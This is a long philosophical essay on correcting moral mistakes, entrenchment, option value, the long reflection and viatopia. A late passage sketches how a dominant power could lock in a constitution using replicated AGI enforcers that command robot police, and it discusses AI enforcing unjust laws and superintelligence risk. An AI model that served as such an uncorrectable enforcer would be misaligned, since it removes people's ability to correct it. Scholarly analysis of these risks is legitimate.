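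It is also a bad sign if people stop looking for objections once they find an argument for what they already wanted to do, or can't say what would change their minds. A simple check is to swap the parties' positions and see whether the argument still seems convincing. A supporter of sterilisation could have asked himself whether he would accept the same reasoning from a board that had classified his own daughter as unfit.

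## Keeping laws, institutions and plans open to moral correction

Societies correct their moral mistakes much more slowly than individuals do. A supporter of sterilisation in 1927 could have changed his mind in an afternoon, but Virginia didn't repeal the law under which doctors had sterilised Carrie Buck until 1974. This delay matters a great deal if, as Williams argues, a moral catastrophe is probably under way now. He asks what a society should do about a wrong it hasn't yet identified.

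One answer is to hedge. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter morally can become vegan in case they do. Williams thinks hedging sometimes makes sense but cannot work as a general policy. On many issues, the opposite error would be just as bad. A country that fights fewer foreign wars to avoid unjustified bloodshed may be abandoning people it has a duty to rescue from tyrants. Hedges also compete for resources, since money spent on conserving the environment can't be spent on feeding people. Finally, people can't hedge against mistakes they haven't thought of.

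Hedging is still worthwhile when it requires little sacrifice, as it did for the minister who subsidised lentils. Suppose again that a society faces fifteen independent risks of catastrophic error, each with a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and can hedge completely against five of them. Its chance of at least one such error falls from 54 to 40 per cent, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the danger.

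Williams also considers a society that tries to stay innocent by doing as little as possible, or even by letting itself go extinct. It might avoid wrongs like slavery. But it would fail in any duty it had to help others, and its children would know no more about right and wrong than their parents did.

He recommends that societies prepare in advance to recognise and stop the wrong, whatever it turns out to be. If it has a million victims a year, ending it a year earlier spares a million people, whether the year is saved in recognising it or in stopping it. Stopping a wrong can take a long time. Parliament abolished slavery 46 years after British campaigners founded their society against the slave trade.

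### How institutions spread false moral beliefs

To find mistakes sooner, Williams wants a "marketplace of ideas" in which good ideas outcompete bad ones and reach the people who make decisions. He fears that his own society lacks one, because many voters and legislators still reject evolution or believe that vaccines cause autism. He leaves the details to others and refers readers to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who calls the subject social moral epistemology, the study of how institutions and social practices help or hinder people in forming true beliefs that bear on morality. *Social moral epistemology and the tasks of ethics* describes its focus as the interaction between individuals' virtues and vices and the workings of institutions. For example, an honest and kind person may do great wrong because her school and newspaper taught her something false and she had good reason to trust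 them.

Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, argues that false factual beliefs can subvert people's morality. A man who thinks governments should protect public health may come to support sterilisation once experts assure him that poverty is hereditary, even though his principles haven't changed. Forst (2021), in *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, questions whether a person can firmly grasp justice if she is blind to the injustice around her. If Forst is right, better information may not be enough, because such a person will resist it. Eugenics gives both views some support, since eugenic reformers were mistaken partly about facts and partly about morality.

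Buchanan and Powell regard inequality as an especially strong source of bias, partly because discrimination can produce evidence that seems to justify it. If a society gives women only the most basic education and confines them to menial work, few can show what they are capable of, and honest observers will see what looks like proof that women are less rational. Inequality can also make people callous. Buchanan and Powell cite a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approves because she thinks this will teach people not to throw stones into their governors' gardens.

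A society may have to reduce an injustice before most of its members can see that it is one, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that reflection will come before reform. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without any scruples. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. His case is hard to reconcile with Brown's view that people had more or less known all along that slavery was wrong, though Newton could be an exception.

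If private conscience fails in this way, societies need to protect the people who might challenge it. Eugenics flourished even in countries with free speech and a free press, but Catholics and other critics could oppose it there. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people over several decades, while Nazi Germany, where opposition was dangerous, sterilised about 400,000 in twelve years. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

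The people a policy affects also need a say in judging it. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, defends the pragmatist idea that people can test moral principles through "experiments in living", and argues that such tests are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps design and interpret them. After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour, and freed people's objections to the terms helped shape what others understood by freedom. Planters might have called an experiment a success because it produced a harvest, even if the workers knew they were not free to leave.

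Experts in different fields need to talk to each other, as in Williams's example of the dolphins, but they also need to be able to doubt each other. Buchanan and Powell list misplaced deference among the practices that distort moral judgement. The judges who upheld Virginia's law took the science of heredity on trust. An outsider who asked how anyone knew that Buck's baby was an "imbecile" might have done more good than another geneticist.

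Reforms like these may face opposition from the people best placed to carry them out. *Ideology and Revolution* (2025) explains social change as the result of a perpetual struggle between "hierarchs", who defend domination, and resisters. If that is even partly true, powerful people will often have a motive to keep others believing something false. Legal protection for critics will then matter more than improving the quality of debate.

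### Victims who cannot complain

Hens and future people can't take part in correcting laws, institutions or plans. In *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) look for lessons that campaigners against animal farming could use. Formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano wrote and lectured for the campaign against the slave trade, and their testimony was hard to dismiss. The comparison is limited because farmed animals depend entirely on people who take up their cause.

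A representative has to decide what her clients need. Researchers can learn a good deal about what hens need by letting the birds choose between different conditions and measuring how hard they will work to reach a nest. But these experiments don't show how much a hen's preferences matter morally, so the representative has to judge that herself. A legislature that appoints an animal lover or an egg producer to the post has already half decided the question. It would do better to hear an advocate for each side, as a court does, and to require both to state what would change their minds.

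Researchers cannot run choice experiments on people who do not exist yet, and present policies will help determine who those people are. Wales has a commissioner to speak for future generations, but the commissioner can only guess at their values. They will probably want to be able to change laws they find unjust. A legislature can therefore help them without knowing what they will believe, by leaving them able to correct its mistakes.

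### The Corwin Amendment

The constitutional amendment that Congress passed in 1861 looks like the opposite of keeping laws open to moral correction. It would have prohibited any later amendment giving Congress the power "to abolish or interfere" with slavery in the states. On the plainest reading, which Williams adopts, later generations could never have lifted this ban. He thinks even a disastrous war was better than a permanent ban.

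But *Stopping Time* (Bryant, 2003), which Williams cites for the history, argues that a later amendment could have repealed the Corwin Amendment in the usual way. The convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787 had ignored the amendment procedure then in force, which required every state to agree, and claimed its authority directly from the people. In Bryant's view, a revolutionary body of that kind could limit future amendments, and it did so by guaranteeing each state an equal vote in the Senate. The Corwin Amendment's supporters claimed no such authority and relied on the Constitution's ordinary procedure. Bryant argues that whatever people can do under that procedure, they can also undo, just as one Congress can repeal another's laws. I-CONnect's *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment* argues instead that the amendment ruled out any change to itself. The Civil War began before any court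 had to decide the question.

The legal question may have mattered less than it seems, because the Constitution was already very rigid. Three quarters of the states have to ratify an amendment. In early 1861, 15 of the 34 states allowed slavery. If those 15 had kept refusing to ratify, they could have blocked an amendment abolishing slavery until the Union had 60 states. It still has only 50, and it took a war to break the slave states' resistance.

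Even a repealable amendment could have had an effect. Senator James Simmons of Rhode Island argued that states that had solemnly ratified it would never go back on their word. Bryant points out that Congress has never proposed to reduce a state's representation in the Senate.

Whether a defender of slavery had good reason to vote against the amendment therefore depends on how long it would have lasted. About four million people were enslaved, and the war killed around 700,000 soldiers. If each soldier lost forty years, they lost 28 million years of life in total. This comparison assumes that a year of slavery is as bad as the loss of a year of life, and that the amendment would have prevented the war. For someone certain that slavery was wrong, the amendment would then have done more harm than good if it prolonged slavery by more than seven years. For someone who thought there was only a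 10 per cent chance that slavery was wrong, the threshold is 70 years. Such a person should have opposed a permanent lock, as Williams says, but perhaps not one that voters could have removed within a generation. Assuming that the amendment would have prevented the war favours the amendment, because seven states had already left the Union and it would probably not have brought them back.

Congress set no deadline for ratifying the Corwin Amendment, so the states could in theory still adopt it. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Repealing Rhode Island's Ratification of the Corwin Amendment* (2026) withdrew the approval the state had given in May 1861.

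### Prohibition, expiry dates and reserves

The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in 1920, wrote a ban on the alcohol trade into the US Constitution instead of giving Congress the power to ban it. Williams sees this as hubris, because legislators who had never lived under national Prohibition made it hard for their successors to change, even though those successors would know much more about its effects.

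The states repealed the Prohibition amendment in 1933, less than fourteen years after it took effect. Yet Bryant notes that several prominent opponents, including the lawyer Clarence Darrow and the journalist Walter Lippmann, at first thought repeal impossible and urged people to defy the law instead. People may not try to change a rule they believe is permanent, so it is less reassuring that the Corwin Amendment could legally have been repealed. Enslaved people also could not vote, unlike those who suffered under Prohibition.

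Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. People who have lived under the law then have to choose to keep it. Similarly, the US Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves, but only until 1808, and no amendment could change this before then. The bargain was terrible, but it would have been worse without the end date. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could.

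Expiry dates are dangerous for laws that protect those with little power. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before they changed their voting rules, at first for only five years. Congress renewed the requirement several times. If it had failed to act even once, Black voters would have lost the protection without anyone deciding that they no longer needed it. A law that gave hens more space would be even more at risk of lapsing, since hens can't lobby for its renewal. A compulsory review is safer than automatic expiry for such laws.

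Correcting a mistake also costs money. If Americans decided to stop eating animals, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, and farmers would have to plant different crops. Williams therefore wants societies to save for moral emergencies, just as they stockpile supplies for military ones. When Britain abolished slavery, it paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and borrowed most of it. It needed no special fund because lenders trusted it. So Williams's warning against running up huge debts is more persuasive than his case for a stockpile, which would tie up money that could be spent fighting wrongs people already recognise.

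### Rigidity outside the law

People also build their values into towns and roads, which no legislature can repeal. Williams mentions American towns where nobody can get around without a car, which would have to be almost entirely rebuilt if people found they had to give up private cars. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe how Atlanta deliberately routed a motorway to serve, in its mayor's words, as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities", and the road is still there after the end of the segregation laws.

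A donor's will can bind later generations to the donor's moral mistakes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune for a school for poor, white, male orphans. The school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968, after years of litigation and protest. Girard could have made his generous gift far more useful by allowing his trustees to change the terms.

AI systems trained on present values could also make those values harder to change. A language model learns from what people have written and from their ratings of its answers, so it can pick up the moral blind spots of its time and reinforce them in its users. Gabriel and Ghazavi asked in 2021 how a society could keep such errors out of AI, and pointed to Buchanan's work. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tried a technical approach in *ProgressGym* (2024), training 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth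 to the twenty-first century, two for each century, and testing whether other systems could follow or predict the changes in values. In the prediction test, a system scored well if its values were close to those of later centuries. This measures progress only if later values are better, and a nineteenth-century system could have scored higher by anticipating eugenics. By 2025 MacAskill was worried about AI enforcing institutions as well as reinforcing opinions. Developers can retrain a model, but if AI systems enforced an unjust law, there might be no officials left who could refuse to carry it out.

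### What rigidity protects

Williams worries mostly that good changes will come too late, but it can also be too easy to make bad ones. In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, to let Hitler's government make laws that departed from the constitution. If Buchanan and Powell are right that people care less about outsiders when they feel threatened, we should expect people to be tempted by such changes again.

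Article 79(3) of West Germany's 1949 constitution bars any amendment that would abolish the federal system or affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law (Deutscher Bundestag, *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, 2012). Lawyers call this an eternity clause. It still leaves room for moral change. Germans have amended the rest of the constitution dozens of times, and in 2002 they added the protection of animals to Article 20a.

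It is hard to know how much such a clause would have achieved in 1933. The government had already arrested Communist deputies, and stormtroopers filled the building during the vote. A clause could not have stopped them, but officials and judges would have found it harder to tell themselves that everything was legal.

Eternity clauses can also protect bad values. *Unamendability and Exclusion* (2018) gives the example of Romania, whose constitution permanently fixes the official language and defines the state as "national" and "unitary". This made a nationalist project central to an otherwise liberal constitution. In *Author Interview*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, the legal scholar Silvia Suteu says that such clauses are spreading and are more open to abuse than people have recognised.

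### Deciding what to entrench

A legislature could sort its provisions in the following order.

1. *Protect the means of correction.* Regular elections, freedom to criticise and independent courts are the best candidates for entrenchment, because a society that loses them will also find it harder to get them back.
2. *Prefer minimum protections to limits on protection.* A ban on torture leaves later generations free to protect more beings in more ways. The Corwin Amendment would have prevented them from doing so.
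3. *Set a review for when evidence will arrive.* If a few years' experience will show whether a law works, the legislature should fix a date for looking at it again, and decide in advance who would suffer if it lapsed by accident.
4. *Leave everything else to ordinary law.*

The second step needs care, because protecting one group can burden another. In 1983 Irish voters added the right to life of the unborn to their constitution, and in 2018 they voted to remove it. Which vote people consider the mistake will depend on their view of abortion.

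Arithmetic can help a legislature decide whether to entrench a provision in difficult cases. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the provision is right. If it leaves the provision open, a later majority has a 20 per cent chance of dropping it if it is right and a 60 per cent chance of correcting it if it is wrong. Entrenchment would prevent both, so it has a 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent, chance of preventing a mistaken repeal and a 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, chance of preventing a correction. If these matter equally, the legislature should entrench the provision. At 70 per cent confidence the figures are 14 and 18 per cent, so it should not. The break-even point is 75 per cent confidence, but it rises to about 97 per cent if keeping a wrong provision would be ten times as bad as losing a right one.

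Legislators are likely to overstate their confidence in a law, as the supporters of Prohibition presumably would have, so they should make it no harder to change than the danger requires. If they fear a temporary panic, they can require two votes on a constitutional amendment with a general election between them, as Sweden does. Only a threat that could outlast several elections justifies anything close to a permanent ban on changing the law. Even then, protecting a broad principle is safer than protecting a detailed policy, because courts can apply the principle to cases its drafters never imagined.

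The foundation's leader can use the same steps. She might have the foundation's rules require it to publish its mistakes and pay outside critics. She might also review its choice of causes every five years and leave particular grants to her staff. A grant to a charity that will be hard to wind down, such as an orphanage, deserves more thought beforehand than one she can stop next year.

### Sacrifices on the scale of a war

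Williams thinks finding and ending an unrecognised catastrophe is worth "war-scale sacrifice", since it was worth fighting wars to end slavery and the Holocaust. He would consider several sacrifices if there were reason to think they would speed up progress. These include lower living standards to pay for science and education, and less privacy so that researchers could collect more data. They also include a medical system that aimed to keep people productive instead of prolonging the lives or relieving the suffering of the old and dying, and schools that concentrated on the most talented children.

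The comparison with war overlooks an important difference, because soldiers who fought the Nazis knew whom they had to defeat, whereas an unrecognised catastrophe has yet to be identified. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, with a million victims a year, and a 10 per cent chance that a large programme would end it five years sooner. The programme would then spare 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 million, or 250,000 people, in expectation. If each would otherwise lose forty years of healthy life, the programme would save ten million healthy years. The foundation's leader could save as many by spending $1 billion on malaria nets at the price she pays now, whereas one per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year. Nets could not absorb that much money at the same price, and a catastrophe involving billions of animals might have far more than a million victims a year. Still,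 the high probability of moral error is not enough to justify the sacrifice without evidence that it would work.

Some of the sacrifices could also slow moral progress. In the 1950s Alabama tried to force the NAACP, which campaigned for the rights of Black Americans, to hand over its members' names. The Supreme Court stopped the state in 1958. If the state had already held that data, many people might have been too frightened to join. Concentrating on talented children could widen the inequality that Buchanan and Powell consider a source of moral blindness. A health service that valued patients by their productivity would adopt a moral view much like the one that led reformers to sterilise people they thought unfit.

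Williams admits that extreme measures of this kind "may turn out to be among those needing future reversal", but thinks they may be justified in the short run. By his own argument for flexibility, he should prefer reversible measures. A government can cut a research budget that turns out to be wasteful, and households can go back to spending the money on themselves, but a government can't restore the privacy of people whose secrets it has collected or make amends to patients who died in pain.

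## Deciding how long to reflect before an irreversible choice

Some choices cannot be made reversible. Suppose a town can build a dam worth 10 units to it, but the dam would permanently flood a wild valley. The townspeople think there is a 25 per cent chance that wild places matter in themselves, in which case the valley is worth 30 units, and a 75 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. Given these probabilities, they should build the dam, since the valley's expected value is only 7.5. But if they could first learn which view was right, they would build only if the valley was worthless, and could expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30, or 15. If each year without the dam's electricity loses them half a unit, they should be willing to wait up to ten years for the answer.

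The extra 5 units are the option value of leaving the valley dry, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. The arithmetic is the same as for the value of moral information, but the order matters because the answer would be worth nothing if the town built first and asked afterwards.

### A model of waiting

The town could be sure of getting an answer and of still having its valley. A civilisation deciding whether to settle other star systems can't be sure of either. Let *p* be its chance of choosing well if it decides now, and *q* its chance if it reflects for *t* years first. Let *h* be the chance each year that waiting destroys the opportunity, for example because a war breaks out or a rival group settles the stars without asking. The opportunity has a (1 − *h*)ᵗ chance of lasting *t* years, so the civilisation should wait if

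*q*(1 − *h*)ᵗ > *p*

Suppose a society has a 0.3 chance of choosing well now and a 0.6 chance after a century of reflection. If the risk of losing the opportunity to choose is 0.2 per cent a year, waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 0.49, chance of a good outcome. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, waiting gives it only a 0.22 chance, so it should act now. The break-even risk is about 0.69 per cent a year, because the opportunity then has a 0.5 chance of lasting the century.

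A century may also be too short or too long. The civilisation should keep reflecting as long as another year would raise its chance of choosing well by a larger proportion than *h*. Suppose this chance starts at 0.3 and can never exceed 0.9, and each century of reflection closes half of the remaining gap, so the chance rises to 0.6 and then to 0.75. The table shows when to stop.

| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Best time to wait | Chance of a good outcome |
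|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 555 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 240 years | 62% |
| 0.2% | 157 years | 51% |
| 1% | 17 years | 31% |
| 2% | None | 30% |

At a risk of 1 per cent, waiting a century is worse than acting at once, but waiting 17 years is slightly better. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile even when a very long one would be reckless.

Only dangers that waiting creates or prolongs belong in *h*. For example, an asteroid that threatens the civilisation is a reason to hurry only if settlers around other stars would survive the impact.

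The model leaves out several things, most importantly the needs of people alive during the wait. At a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, waiting a century raises the chance of a good outcome by 19 percentage points. The wait is therefore worthwhile only if the loss to the people living through it is less than 19 per cent of the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one. This condition is easily met for someone who thinks that trillions of future lives depend on the choice, but usually not for someone who counts only people already alive, since nearly all of them would die before the century ended.

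In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, if only existing people count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. If someone expects to live another forty years without superintelligence, or a thousand if it cures ageing, then even a 90 per cent chance of immediate death from developing it would raise her life expectancy from forty years to a hundred. Bostrom's models are more careful and allow for progress in safety, but they still suggest that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of them, the best plan is to move quickly and then pause briefly.

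Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of argument abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people the calculation is meant to benefit, but he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament". That role seems fair, because a delay that matters little to the far future can still deprive someone who is old or ill now of any chance to benefit, and a model that leaves such people out will favour waiting too much.

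### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity wait before doing anything irreversible on a very large scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides the future into three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then holds a "long reflection" to work out what is valuable, and only afterwards tries to achieve its full potential.

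The model shows why safety has to come before a long reflection. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites Ord's estimates of extinction risk, which are about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. Even at one in a hundred, it would be 37 per cent. A 10,000-year reflection that raised the chance of choosing well from 0.3 to 0.9 would be worthwhile only if the yearly extinction risk was below about one in 9,000.

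MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, which he said would be "absolutely nothing" if humanity might last for billions of years. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary of other proposals in which Ord suggests centuries or more, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, on another occasion, perhaps a million. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, quotes the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which left open whether humanity is likely to be in a situation that warrants such a period, and how to bring one about.

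Ord argues from astronomy that humanity can wait before expanding into space. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, but he estimates that each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of what humanity could otherwise reach. A delay of ten thousand years would lose about two parts in a million. On this measure, reducing the risk of extinction even slightly matters far more than setting off early. But the estimate leaves out what people would miss during those ten thousand years and the risk that someone sets off anyway.

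### Whether anyone could start it or keep it going

Stocker doubts that humanity could reach safety without first making the choices it was supposed to reflect on. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill hopes that people with enhanced intelligence would do some of the reflecting, but one of the main questions they would need to settle is whether to alter human nature, and a decision against it would come too late.

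The best reply to the charge that the plan is impossible is that a safety measure can be worthwhile even if it closes some options. Suppose a measure reduces the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but rules out a quarter of the good outcomes. If the civilisation in the model waits a century, its chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.41, compared with 0.22 without the measure. But anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal to Stocker, because people would have to make some irreversible choices with the values they already have. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, also mentions the argument that such trade-offs are everywhere, so it makes little sense to divide the future into separate stages for safety and reflection.

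Stocker's next objection is that someone would break the agreement. Whoever settles the galaxy first may gain more by doing so than by waiting for everyone to finish thinking. The Allies built nuclear weapons, despite the danger to humanity, partly to avoid being second. If ten groups could break the agreement, and each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would be about 1 per cent a year, which is too high for a century's wait to be worthwhile in the model. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* strengthens the objection by finding that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

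Stocker goes further and says that if everyone knew they could gain by breaking the agreement, they would know it had no chance of lasting. This is too strong. In 1959 twelve countries signed a treaty that froze all territorial claims in Antarctica, and it has held since. This is an easy case, because Antarctica is hard to make money from and the treaty's signatories can inspect each other's bases. But it shows that people can hold off on claiming territory for decades if they can see what the others are doing and expect to gain little by cheating.

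Stocker thinks the best reply to his own objection is that the reflection might be quick. By one estimate, all humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second, so it could repeat all human thought in a millionth of a second. He answers that people would still have to safely reach the point of building such a computer, and that a reflection lasting a few days would no longer be the long stage of history that Ord describes.

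The second answer only shows that "long" was the wrong word. More seriously, moral philosophy may depend on more than the amount of thinking. Stocker observes that Thucydides, who wanted to write for all time, could not have written his history without living through a particular war. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and people in a long reflection might be just as blind to whatever their own society depended on. If they had reached that stage by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, they would have a motive to conclude that such systems don't matter.

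There may also be no single answer. Stocker draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that genuine values can conflict so deeply that no society could realise them all. No city could combine, at their best, the broad political participation Athens offered its citizens and the disciplined military life of Sparta. Reflection could still be useful without ending in agreement. It could help people rule out some futures that nearly everyone would regret, and find ways for those with different values to live apart or trade. MacAskill points to Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals and anyone may leave. Even this needs agreement on some rules, such as how a community may treat its children and animals.

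### The price of holding still

Hanson objects to the controls that a long reflection would need. Many irreversible changes come from millions of small choices about technology, work and family. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that nobody could undo with reasonable effort. A world government would have to interfere far more to prevent all such changes for centuries than to prevent a nuclear war. People would grow up used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. A small group could then keep the arrangement going forever if ending it required broad agreement.

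Some people in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, attribute the disagreement to a difference in values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future run by computer copies of human minds, and he does not seem to mind that such a future would contain little of what people now care about. This difference may explain why he is less worried than they are about uncontrolled change, but it doesn't answer his point about control, which someone with ordinary values could also make.

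A better reply is to restrict far less. A government could forbid permanent claims to other star systems while leaving people free to invent things, move house and start religions. It could also give the ban a sunset clause, so that a small group could not prolong it by refusing to agree. But both remedies revive Stocker's worry. People who are free to invent things may invent a way around the ban, and a ban that lapses easily is more likely to lapse before the reflection is finished. A long reflection would have to avoid both dangers throughout, which is a strong reason to prefer a short one.

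Stocker asks why the 500 generations living through a long reflection should give up their own interests for descendants more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat living people as "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Extending lifespans would let people hope to see the result, but whether to do so would itself be one of the choices under reflection.

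How much they would sacrifice depends on what the reflection rules out. People today don't suffer from being unable to settle Andromeda, and a safe and wealthy society that put off only that decision might be a better place to live than any that has existed. Herzen's complaint is much stronger if the ban covers medicine. If a council withheld a treatment for ageing for a thousand years while it considered whether people should live longer, everyone who died in the meantime would have a grievance that no benefit to later generations could make up for.

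### Viatopia

MacAskill has since moved to a more general idea. His *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in January 2026, defines viatopia as an intermediate state in which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state. People can often recognise a good intermediate goal without knowing their final one. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see the point of an education, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground for a better view.

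MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which tries to design an ideal society and then aims for it. People have done this since Plato's *Republic*, and most of the results now look dreadful. The other alternative is to fix the most urgent problems one by one, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the writer Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill thinks this approach has a lot of merit, but compares it to climbing the nearest slope, which may not lead to the highest hill. People could not use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow it down and become wiser and better at cooperating first.

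His list of conditions is provisional. Some are things a society would want whatever its goals: wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He models these on the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which any rational person wants whatever else she wants. The other conditions concern a society's ability to choose its direction. It should keep many futures possible, motivate and help people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its way of making decisions should help people achieve what they value, and the society should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these conditions.

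A footnote in MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would qualify, which is surprising for an idea that began as a period of safety. The standard is also very demanding. MacAskill estimates the future's expected value at 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible outcome's, so it would have to rise at least fivefold to qualify.

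David Mathers, replying to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The answer depends on which condition of viatopia they are describing. People can observe within a few decades whether a society avoids wars, and nearly everyone can agree on what counts as a war. It is harder to check whether better arguments are winning, because people disagree about which arguments are better.

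Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written a good deal about this difficulty, thinks it may be fatal. He says that most people lack the intellectual capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI seems likely to make things worse, or at least not sufficiently better. He also thinks that people adopt moral views largely to gain status, and that few will discuss this because admitting it would lose them status. He believes a solution needs a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. That requirement is too strong, since scientists made progress long before anyone had a convincing account of scientific method. But scientists could correct their mistakes through experiments, and the experimental evidence that reflection improves moral judgement is weak.

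A commenter, Simon, proposes markets as a route to viatopia, with taxes on harmful side effects and laws against monopoly, because he says well-functioning markets maximise social welfare. Ord replies that economists haven't proved this. They have proved that such markets reach a point where nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, and a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. Simon accepts that his proposal would depend heavily on redistribution. That would require a view about who should get what, which is part of what the reflection was supposed to supply.

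Tristan Katz objects to offering any positive vision of the transition to superintelligence. He says that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority is to delay it until people can make it safe, and that an attractive picture of the result might mislead them.

### Starting with a month

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests two ways a society might reach a long enough reflection. The country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, which is short enough that it might keep its lead. The people in charge, with better AI advice than anyone has now, could then decide that they need another month, and later perhaps several more. Alternatively, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after human-level AI, covering matters such as the rights of AIs and the ownership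 of space. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a constitution for one year and meet again.

Reflecting in a series of pauses, each requiring a fresh decision, is the best available reply to the charge that nobody would agree to a long reflection, because nobody has to. It also helps with Hanson's worry. However, a reflection that depends on repeated votes could easily end early. If each vote to extend has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a series of one-month pauses has only a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the first pause lasts a month and each later one is twice as long as the last, six extensions are enough to pass ten years, and the chance of winning all six votes is 74 per cent. So the extensions would have to lengthen quite quickly, and the longer they get, the more they resemble the controls Hanson fears.

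The same process can also go badly. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can hold on to power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After six such terms they would have ruled for 630 years, even though they could not have entrenched themselves permanently at the outset. A one-month emergency council could extend its power in the same way. It differs from a dictatorship only if people outside it can refuse the next extension, so they need to settle that before the first month begins.

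### Which choices really are irreversible

Societies could settle into a lasting state, even though empires and religions that once seemed permanent have disappeared. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always ends up in one slot. Societies have changed partly because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, and inventions and foreign rivals upset plans. MacAskill thinks technology could remove each of these causes.

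He describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. The power would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand and enforce the constitution, and put the AGI in charge of robot soldiers and police. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so no accident could destroy them all. From time to time it would reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's systems.

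A ruler who never died, or who could choose the next generation's preferences, would not need any of this. Subjects designed to approve of the regime would not have to be watched. Designing people's preferences could also end moral progress without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who designed their children to reliably hold respectable opinions would stop it. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a religious believer might make himself unable to doubt in order to prove his devotion.

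Settling space could have permanent effects even if nobody intended them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them. MacAskill says sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the other reachable galaxies, would probably take no more than a few hours of the Sun's energy. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

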